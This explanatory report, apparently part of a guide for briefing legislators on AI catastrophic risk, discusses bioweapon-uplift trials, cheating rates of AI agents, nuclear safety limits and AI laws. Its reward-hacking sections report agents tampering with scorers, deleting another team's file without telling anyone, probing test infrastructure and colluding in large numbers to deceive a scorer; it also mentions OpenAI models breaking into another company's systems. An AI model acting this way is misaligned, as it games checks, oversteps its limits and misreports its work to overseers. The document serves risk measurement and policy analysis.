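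In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

| Group | Average score | Difference from internet only | Ratio that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
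| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 percentage points | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 percentage points | 2.53 |

These percentages are scores for written plans. They don't mean that 63% of people with Opus 4 succeeded, or that the model made success 2.5 times as likely. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. If success means a plan with no such error, the success rate was zero in all three groups, so no ratio can be calculated. With so few people, though, a rate of zero is weak evidence. Even if 28% of people could write a plan with no critical errors with the model's help, a group of nine would include none of them about one time in twenty.

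Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out a dangerous level of help, and released the model with stronger protections.

The uncertainty supports that caution. In its account of the trial, Anthropic doesn't specify whether the ± figures are standard deviations or confidence intervals. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If they are 95% confidence intervals, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include the limit of 2.8.

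No model could have reached the upper limit of 5, because the internet group used for comparison scored 25%, and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores, 0.8 was also impossible, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If the internet group had scored 10%, Opus 4's 63% would have produced a ratio of 6.3 and exceeded the limit. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's discussion gives only a ratio of 1.53, which could mean a rise from 25% to about 38% or from 2% to about 3%.

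A written plan is also far from a working weapon. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations and isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which people carried out basic biology procedures in a real laboratory. The trial found no evidence that Claude helped, but only eight people took part, and those with just the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to improve on their results. Anthropic took their success as a sign that a lack of hands-on experience may hold novices back less than many experts assume. By September 2025 it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study to investigate further.

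*Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar trial of a newer model, in which people doing a virology task averaged 27% without the model and 68% with it. That is a difference of 41 percentage points and a ratio of 2.5, the same ratio as for Opus 4. The matching ratios don't show that Anthropic's models had stopped improving, because the Opus 4 trial concerned acquiring a weapon rather than virology. Critical errors are a better measure of progress because they were compared for two models on the same task. People made 4.3 on average with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. That is 2.3 fewer errors, or about 35%, though 4.3 critical errors may still be enough to ruin a plan.

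In many biology evaluations, the model takes an exam and there are no human participants. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests. Once scores are that high, a test can't distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. On a harder virology exam, human experts average 22% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Reporting this as "two and a half times the expert score" is accurate, but the exam tests knowledge, and the link from knowledge to harm has to be estimated separately. In the epidemic forecasts, experts used their judgement to make that link when they estimated the risk if AI matched virologists on a test.

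### How often AI agents cheat

Evaluators also measure how models behave without an attacker. One common concern is reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) finds a way to look successful without doing the job properly. Gray Swan tested 20 models and published the share of runs in which each one reward hacked, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. The lowest and highest rates were these:

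| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with cheating | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| Cheating runs per 10,000 | 80 | 6,280 |

The difference is 62 percentage points and the ratio is about 79. The difference is more stable. If more testing showed that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.4% of runs, the ratio would double to 157, while the difference would barely change. A ratio is unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero, because a few runs can change it greatly.

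A cheating rate of 0.8% comes to 8,000 cases over a million runs, though the percentage may sound negligible. If every run carries the same independent risk, someone who gives the agent 100 tasks has a 55% chance of getting at least one dishonest result (1 − 0.992^100 = 0.55), and nearly everyone who gives it 1,000 tasks would get at least one.

The rates are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Over a million runs, that interval corresponds to between 12,000 and 78,000 cases.

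An average over 25 scenarios can hide a concentrated problem. A model that averages 0.8% might cheat in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the rest. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that scenario would face the 20% rate.

### From test runs to real use

Real use has a different mix of tasks from any test. If only 1% of real tasks offer a tempting shortcut like the ones in the test, and agents never cheat on the others, a tested cheating rate of 0.8% becomes 0.008% in real use, or 80 cases in a million runs. But people may also give agents longer jobs than those in the test, with more chances to cheat in each.

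The choice of tasks can affect an evaluation's result more than the choice of model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. Because the figure comes from one set of tasks, it would be misleading to quote it as the model's general rate of cheating.

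Evaluators also have to detect cheating. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions and label any that broke the rules. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the reviewing model may miss some cases. False alarms, however, raise the measured rate, and they matter most for agents that rarely cheat. For example, a reviewer might catch 80% of cheating runs but also flag 0.5% of honest ones. If it flags 0.8% of all runs, the true cheating rate is a little under 0.4%, and more than half of the flagged runs are honest.

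Multiplying a rate by a number of runs can give the wrong average, because the rate may change when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of them in networks of 256. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, which is a difference of 42 percentage points, or 22 times the rate. Cheating still spread when it was rejected, with 34% of agents cheating after they saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat.

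Something similar happened outside Vaid's experiments in July 2026. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer of a cybersecurity test. A rate measured on single agents would have predicted this incident poorly. "0.8% of a million runs" could describe 8,000 separate small cheats or one incident involving 8,000 agents, which are very different risks for a regulator.

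A rate also does not measure the damage each case does. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may find more harmful methods that are harder to detect. A briefing could therefore show the rate falling over several years while the risk rises.

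Data on severity are poor. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier rated 41% of them as negligible and 3.4%, or 121 complaints, as severe. The 3.4% doesn't justify predicting 272 severe cases among the 8,000 above, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a trivial annoyance, and only 6% of the complaints concerned reward hacking. The collection can't give a rate of misbehaviour either, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

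### Before and after an instruction not to cheat

Developers can try to reduce cheating by training a model differently or giving it clearer instructions. Kouremetis (2026) tested clearer instructions in *Every Model Cheats*. Twenty-two models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks three times: with no mention of cheating, with a request to solve the task legitimately, and with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

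| Format | Effect of the instructions |
|---|---|
| Rates before and after | 33.0% falls to 8.5% |
| Absolute reduction | 24.5 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 74% |
| Cheating runs per 10,000 | 3,300 falls to 850 |
| Runs needed to prevent one case of cheating | About 4 |

Both the absolute and relative figures sound impressive here because the baseline was high. For an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs, a 74% cut would prevent only about 59 cases of cheating in 10,000 runs.

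There is little reason to expect the 74% to apply elsewhere, however. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four seemed to cheat more when given one of the instructions. Each model made only 23 runs with each instruction, so a single extra case raises its rate by more than 4 percentage points, and some of those increases may be due to chance. The models that still cheated also changed their methods, from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A regulator who saw only the average would miss this shift towards behaviour that may be more dangerous. The experiment changed only the instructions, so it does not show what safety training achieves.

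Cheating makes capability results unreliable. When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The reported score was 15.4 percentage points too high, or about 1.6 times the honest score, and for some models it was up to 5 times the honest score. An evaluator who reports that a model "passed 40% of hacking tasks" should say whether anyone checked how the model passed them.

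Earlier audits had found much less cheating, and part of the difference may come from the choice of denominator. Kouremetis compares cheating in 37.1% of successful runs in the new experiment with 0.3% of all logs in one earlier audit and 3.4% of successful runs in another. If 40 of 100 runs succeed and 10 of those involve cheating, the cheating rate is 10% of all runs or 25% of successful runs. A briefing should state the denominator for every rate.

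### Which comparison to report

An uplift figure also depends on what the comparison group may use, so the same score can produce different but correct uplift figures. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which was 38 percentage points higher than the group with only the internet (2.5 times as high) and 21 points higher than the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (1.5 times as high).

Comparing a model's results with a baseline that uses no AI measures AI's total contribution. A legislature needs this comparison when it asks whether AI has made an attack easier. Anthropic measures success on weapons tasks against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Such comparisons are becoming harder to run because search engines now answer many questions with a language model. Researchers who give a control group "only the internet" have to say whether that includes AI-generated answers.

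The better comparison for a decision about releasing one model is with the best tools attackers already have, because the difference is the model's marginal risk. Anthropic justifies its internet-only groups on roughly these grounds, calling the internet the most easily accessible alternative. But anyone can now download capable AI models too. If 8% of people in the invented trial can already complete the task with a free model, a new model that raises this to 10% adds 2 percentage points, not 5. Conversely, a developer that compares its model with a tool few attackers can obtain will understate what the release adds.

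Developers often compare a new model with their previous one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges the model "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Such comparisons are quick to make and useful for spotting sudden jumps. However, they reassure a regulator only as far as the judgement about the earlier model was sound, and small increases compound. If each new model raises the success rate by a fifth, ten releases take it from 5% to 31%, although every report could truthfully describe a modest increase. Comparisons with existing tools can drift in the same way, because those tools come to include each released model. Evaluators can expose the drift by including a group without AI in every round and publishing its success rate beside the others.

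## Matching figures to legal and regulatory limits

A regulator can compare a figure with a limit only if the two are in the same units. Suppose a law allows a new AI model to add at most one catastrophic cyberattack per 1,000 years, and a developer reports that its model makes such attacks 5% more likely. If attackers would otherwise succeed once a century, the model adds one attack per 2,000 years and is within the limit, but if they would otherwise succeed once a decade, it adds one per 200 years and exceeds it.

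The limit in this example is absolute, because it is a number of events per year. A relative limit would cap the added risk at a percentage of the existing risk, such as 5%. The developer's figure could then be checked against the limit without a baseline, but the number of attacks the law allowed would depend on the existing risk.

### How the nuclear regulator uses both

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has numerical safety goals that are relative and rules for plant changes that are absolute. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the two goals, which the Commission adopted in 1986:

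- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The Commission considered 0.1% low enough that a plant's neighbours would have no special reason to worry. Analysts apply the goals by converting them into absolute risks, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) works through the conversion. For example, if 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the first goal allows 5 in 10 million. If more dangerous roads doubled the accident rate, the goal would allow reactors to be twice as dangerous.

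An NRC guide for changes to existing plants uses core damage frequency, the number of times per year of operation that analysts expect a reactor's fuel to suffer severe damage. The guide tests both the increase in this frequency and the total.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, usually without a calculation of the total |
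| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be under 1 in 10,000 |
| Over 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose two plants each propose a change that raises their core damage frequency by 10%. At a plant that starts at 3 in 100,000, the change adds 3 in 1,000,000, and the NRC will consider it. At a plant that starts at 2 in 10,000, it adds 2 in 100,000, and the NRC normally won't. A second set of limits, ten times stricter, covers large releases of radioactive material that happen before people nearby can get to safety.

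The NRC's relative health goals describe what the public should be able to expect, but it also uses absolute frequencies, partly because engineers can calculate them more reliably. To test a plant against the health goals directly, engineers also have to model how radiation would spread and whom it would harm. When the Commission first proposed a limit on core melts in 1982, it cited the large uncertainties in such calculations. It also wanted to emphasise preventing accidents, and it later noted that severe core damage can erode public confidence.

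These numbers are less rigid than they look. In 1990 the Commission decided that the estimates were still too uncertain for its numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. The guide describes the boundaries in the table as approximate and leaves the NRC discretion when it reviews a change. However, operators who approve their own changes may not treat the guidelines as met if their figures exceed them. This stricter rule for self-approval is relevant to AI because developers largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release.

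### The data behind the nuclear limits

According to the law firm Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), the NRC could draw on almost 4,000 years of reactor operating experience by the end of 2025. Even that record is too short to confirm a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year directly, because reactors that exactly met the limit would be expected to have had only 0.4 severe accidents in that time. If we count one, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and assume every reactor carries the same constant risk, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 160,000 a year.

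Pumps, valves and backup generators in nuclear reactors fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates and combine them to estimate the chance of a severe accident. AI regulators have little data for such a calculation. Jackson and colleagues note that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI contributed to an attack, and that incident reports often omit which AI capabilities the attackers used. AI also has no agreed unit of exposure comparable to the reactor-year.

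The nuclear precedent is weakest for deliberate attacks. In its 1983 version of the safety goals, the Commission left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". It intended to keep those risks very low by other means. Many AI catastrophe scenarios involve deliberate attackers, so setting a numerical limit on the risk from those scenarios would mean doing something the nuclear regulator chose not to do.

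### The nuclear goal applied to AI

If the first nuclear goal covered every American instead of a plant's neighbours, it would permit an added risk of 5 in 10 million a year, or about 170 expected deaths a year in a population of 340 million.

| Event | Highest frequency the goal would allow |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Once in 2 million years |
| One person in ten dies | Once in 200,000 years |
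| 100,000 people die | Once in about 590 years |
| 50 people die | 3.4 times a year |

The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 100 times the goal in the first row. AI disasters that killed 50 people every few months would meet that goal, though no legislature would tolerate them. The goal limits the risk to an individual, regardless of how many people die at once. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed correcting for this by giving extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people.

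### Asteroids and a stable background

Astronomers use a relative measure to decide which asteroids deserve attention. The Palermo scale compares the chance that a particular object hits Earth with the chance that any object at least as destructive hits before then:

rating = log₁₀ (chance of impact ÷ (background impacts per year × years until the possible impact))

Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Earth in 20 years, and impacts that destructive happen once in 100,000 years on average. The background chance over 20 years is 1 in 5,000, so the asteroid's chance of impact is half the background chance and it rates −0.3. If the impact were two years away, the asteroid's chance would be five times the background chance and it would rate +0.7.

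This works because discovering one asteroid doesn't make other impacts more common. But a newly released AI model becomes part of the background against which people judge the next one.

### What AI laws ask for

The main laws and codes on catastrophic AI risk contain no limit like the NRC's.

| | Severity threshold | Probability | What is left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Not required | Whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" |
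| New York's RAISE Act | Also set in people harmed and dollars | Not required | How the developer's safety framework handles severe harms |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | No fixed number | An estimate, in words or numbers | Which methods are "state of the art" and which risks are acceptable |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers three routes to a catastrophe: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The law sets thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for an incident's severity but none for its probability, so one developer could treat a 1 in 1,000 annual chance as material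 and another could dismiss it.

The California bill requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for these frameworks. A developer could therefore comply by setting a relative threshold for a test result, such as "twice the success rate of people using the internet".

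Published forecasts don't fit the Californian definition well. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. That damage threshold is a hundred times California's, and the forecast excludes injuries and covers every developer in the world instead of one. For these reasons, a briefer would be wrong to tell legislators that there is "a 62% chance of a catastrophic risk under SB 53."

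SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer who announces that a model "adds only 5%" may be telling the truth but omitting that the baseline has doubled. A court would have to decide whether that is misleading.

New York's law has a similar design. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for harms such as automated crime and AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents.

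The EU Code, which companies can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to asking for a probability. Signatories estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, but they may answer with labels such as "unlikely" and "high". As the workshop's account notes, the Code calls for state-of-the-art methods without defining them, and researchers don't agree on what they are. Two companies could therefore report the same risk in forms the regulator can't compare.

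These laws may eventually produce some of the missing data. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. To interpret these counts, legislators will still need to know how much people used the models. If incidents rise from five a year to ten, AI may have become more dangerous, or people may have used it four times as much while each use became safer.

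### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers' safety policies let them relax their safeguards if another company has released something equally dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

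A good argument for these clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but it still inconveniences scientists and other legitimate users.

But several companies can use the same argument. Suppose the annual chance of an attack is 1% if neither of two new models is available and 2% if one or both are. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds no risk given that the other's is available, even though the two models together double the risk.

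The baseline also moves over time, for example when a developer compares each new model with the previous one. The next table shows a hypothetical risk that starts at 1% a year and rises with each release by 5% of its previous level.

| Releases | Annual risk | Compared with the start | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 1.05 times | 0.05 percentage points |
| 5 | 1.28% | 1.28 times | 0.06 percentage points |
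| 10 | 1.63% | 1.63 times | 0.08 percentage points |
| 20 | 2.65% | 2.65 times | 0.13 percentage points |

By the twentieth release, the same 5% is two and a half times as large in absolute terms as it was at the first.

SB 53 also has a marginal-risk clause, which partly avoids this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if people can find substantially similar information from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a library or a website to show that the information was already available, but not a rival's chatbot. The protection will weaken if people post chatbot answers on public websites.

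Another remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, as Anthropic does by using the tools of 2023 as its baseline. If a regulator allowed no more than 1.5 times the risk in a fixed year, the ninth release in the table's sequence would exceed the limit, even though its risk was only 5% higher than the eighth's. But a fixed baseline requires good records. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on attacks carried out without AI will become harder to find as attackers adopt it, and that experiments with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure AI's effect. Regulators who want a baseline from before AI was widely used should collect the data soon.

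The NRC's remedy is to limit the total risk as well as each increase. A rule it proposed in July 2026 would let operators make some changes without prior approval if each adds less than 5 in 10 million a year to the core damage frequency and the total frequency stays below 1 in 10,000 a year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports the approach. A plant that starts at 2 in 100,000 a year could make about 160 changes of nearly the maximum size before it reached the limit on the total. If the rule instead limited each increase to 5% of the current risk and set no limit on the total, 160 changes could multiply the risk by about 2,500.

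### Risk budgets and numerical thresholds

A risk budget applies the same idea to AI by fixing a total and dividing it among the sources of risk. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) set the total as the expected harm from an AI system over a stated period, counting every possible outcome. They divide this among the system's data, hardware and models, and propose software that watches the system's behaviour and restricts whichever component seems to be exceeding its share. They prove that a system will stay within its budget, but only under stated assumptions. The software can't observe expected harm directly and has to infer it from the system's behaviour, so it could wrongly judge a system to be within budget.

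A budget for expected harm also treats very different dangers as equal. A danger that is certain to kill 100 people a year and one with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing a million both count as 100 expected deaths a year. Legislators who care more about the second danger need a separate limit on the probability of very large events.

Whoever sets a limit also has to decide what it covers. The NRC's limits apply to each reactor, so if 90 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage a year, the chance of it happening at one or more of them would be about 0.9% a year. Likewise, if ten AI developers each had a limit of 0.1% a year for the same kind of catastrophe, the national risk could approach 1% a year.

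Other researchers want thresholds that trigger a response. Jackson and colleagues discuss a method for estimating the probability that an AI-enabled cyberattack exceeds a set level of harm. A high enough probability could lead to an audit or a pause in deployment. The method relies on Bayesian networks, and experts struggle to supply all the probabilities these networks need. The number of relationships to consider grows quickly, from 10 possible pairs among five uncertain quantities to 45 among ten.

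A threshold must also specify which estimate to compare with it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median estimate (5%) would meet a 10% limit, but the mean (16.2%) would exceed it. The NRC compares mean estimates with its safety goals, but its 2026 draft guidance on which accidents a reactor design must withstand uses the upper end of a 95% confidence range. Using the upper end is more cautious, and it gives companies a reason to reduce the uncertainty.

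### Can anyone measure the risk well enough?

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, compare AI with medicine. Regulators who worry that a new drug will damage the liver already know how to detect liver damage, and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Advanced AI may cause disasters that nobody has thought of. A total that leaves them out can be far too low, however carefully analysts estimate the rest.

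Carpenter and colleagues suggest a solution from insurance, which they accept is only partial. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the scenario specifies the street corner, the wind and the size of the blast. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. Repeating this would gradually turn unimagined disasters into ones that people can estimate.

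The objection is strongest against a legal limit on the total risk from AI, because a company could meet the limit by failing to think of some risks. It is weaker against a limit on one specified event, such as an attack that cuts off power to a million people, because analysts know what they are estimating, although they may still overlook some of the ways it could happen.

Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and they don't rely on estimates alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires several layers of protection, including measures to prevent accidents, contain radiation and evacuate people, partly because its risk models may omit failures nobody has foreseen. An AI regulator could similarly require secure storage of model weights or an independent way to shut a system down, whatever risk the developer estimates.

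The Commission also introduced its numbers slowly. It issued trial safety goals in 1983, eight years after the first major study of reactor risk, and barred their use in licensing for two years while staff compared them with past decisions. A legislature could similarly require AI developers to report their estimates in a common unit now, then decide after a trial period whether the estimates are consistent enough to enforce limits based on them.

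## Writing and checking a briefing for legislators

In September 2026, warnings that AI could wipe out humanity reached the US Congress, and within days dozens of members called for action. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger backed him the next day and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

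According to Solender, most of the members who responded were Democrats, and a handful were Republicans. Their proposals included a new committee on AI, a special session of Congress and a ban on superintelligence. Rozen, who covered the response for Reuters, found it broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff. But the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. President Trump had no such concerns, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

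### What Congress was reacting to

There is little sign that the 10% figure caused this response. Coxon's post, which started it, gave a deadline but no probability, and the prediction the senior Democrat dismissed was Coxon's. Neither Solender and Rozen nor Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, mentioned the 10% when describing the response, and none of the lawmakers they quote cites a probability.

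The resignation probably mattered more. Coxon had given up money to speak, which made the warning harder to dismiss as marketing. Axios reported that the post drew over 110 million views. Officials in the Chilean experiments also gave more attention to personal accounts than to statistics.

Congress was already working on AI before Coxon resigned. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced in response on 23 July. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that a week later Senator Amy Klobuchar promised to introduce another bill with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, straight after the August recess. *Autonomous cyberattacks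 fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (IAPP) attributes the Senate bill largely to Coxon's resignation, but the dates show that the resignation can at most have sped it up.

The alarm also did not quickly lead to a law. On 10 September, Gold's sources thought the Senate bill might appear within a week, but by 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Isolating the effect of a number would require giving the same warning to two randomly assigned groups of legislators and including the number for only one group.

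### Evidence from campaigners

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a campaign group. One in three of the parliamentarians publicly backed the group's campaign, which acknowledges a risk of extinction from AI and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems.

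The pitch didn't depend on probabilities. García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" invited the reply "How so?" The pitch instead involved showing lawmakers a 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, who included Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. Lawmakers also needed arguments they could remember and repeat to constituents. Over 80% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and their few staff had little time to research it.

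This is a campaign group's account of its own work. The lawmakers had agreed to meet, so they were probably more receptive than those who ignored the emails, and no comparison group heard a different pitch. A lawmaker can also be persuaded to sign without being able to judge how large the risk is.

A survey of the public suggests that extinction is a poor choice of theme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,063 American adults compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction did worst.

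These scores rank messages against one another without a baseline, so the lowest-ranked message might still move many people, or the highest-ranked one very few. The researchers wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public, and legislators may respond differently. The ranking is also of limited use to someone briefing on a particular bill. If the bill concerns attacks on the power grid, figures about jobs won't help a legislator judge it, even if they rank highly.

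### What goes on the page

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes communication that aims to change what people do from communication that aims to help them decide for themselves. A one-page briefing that aims to help legislators decide for themselves needs eight things, in roughly this order.

1. The decision. Name the vote and what the measure would do. At a conference panel described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger argued that forecasters should start with the questions policymakers care about instead of the research literature.
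2. The event and the period. Describe something that people could agree had happened, and use one period throughout.
3. The baseline. This is the risk if the legislature does nothing, allowing for safeguards that companies would adopt anyway.
4. The risk with and without the measure. Give both as counts out of one fixed total, with percentages beside them. If a measure would make a disaster smaller instead of less likely, give the harm with and without it too.
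5. The relative figure. Put it next to the counts. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, people heard only that the absolute risk was low, although it was 100 to 1,000 times the normal level for the area.
6. The range, and who disagrees. Use numbers. In most of the studies Schneider and colleagues reviewed, numerical ranges did not reduce trust, while vague phrases such as "some uncertainty" sometimes did.
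7. The strength of the evidence. Rate the evidence on the size of the risk separately from the evidence on the measure's effect. Axios notes that inside an AI lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which a legislator has no way of knowing.
8. The cost. Include side effects, and give them in the same form as the benefits. In 2021 British officials deciding on the AstraZeneca vaccine used a set of six charts with benefits on one side and harms on the other. The charts covered different levels of infection, so officials could see how the balance changed with the baseline.

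### A model page

The bill, the people consulted and all the numbers on this page are invented.

> **Advanced AI Access Bill: briefing for the Energy Committee.** Security specialists expect the bill to cut the chance of a major attack on the power grid in 2028 from 2% to 1.2%, while forecasters expect a cut from 0.4% to 0.3%. A major attack here means a cyberattack that cuts off electricity to at least a million people for at least a week. The bill would make AI developers check users' identities before giving them models that can break into industrial control systems. On 14 March the committee votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Without the bill, developers would keep choosing their own checks. Specialists put the risk in that case at 200 in 10,000, and think it would be 50 in 10,000 if advanced AI did not exist. The 10,000 are imaginary versions of the year 2028.

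| | 40 security specialists (median) | 20 forecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the bill | 200 in 10,000 (2%) | 40 in 10,000 (0.4%) |
| Risk with the bill | 120 in 10,000 (1.2%) | 30 in 10,000 (0.3%) |
| Absolute reduction | 80 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Relative reduction | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of no such attack | 98% rises to 98.8% | 99.6% rises to 99.7% |

> The middle half of the specialists put the risk without the bill between 60 and 500 in 10,000. Their estimates of the relative reduction ranged from zero to 70%. Five expected no reduction, because attackers could use foreign models. The forecasters gave lower risks because they thought few groups would attempt such an attack. The evidence on the size of the risk is weak because no attack on this scale has happened here. The evidence on the effect of the checks is moderate. In a trial, they stopped 60 of 100 testers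 who used false identities, but the testers could not switch to another model. The bill would cost $20 million in 2028, and developers would wrongly refuse about 100 of every 10,000 honest applicants. One attack would do about $5 billion of damage, including 200 deaths valued at $10 million each. On average, the bill would avert $40 million of damage in 2028 by the specialists' estimates and $5 million by the forecasters'. Leaving aside the wrongful refusals, the bill covers its cost if it lowers the risk by at least 40 in 10,000.

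Legislators can see from the last figure on the page what their vote depends on. Anyone who trusts the specialists has a good reason to support the bill, since the specialists expect a reduction of 80 in 10,000, but anyone who trusts the forecasters should probably oppose it. The relative reductions of 40% and 25% obscure this because they look fairly similar, while the absolute reductions differ by a factor of eight.

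In this example, each reduction in the table is also the median of the individual estimates of that reduction. If it were not, the writer should note that on the page.

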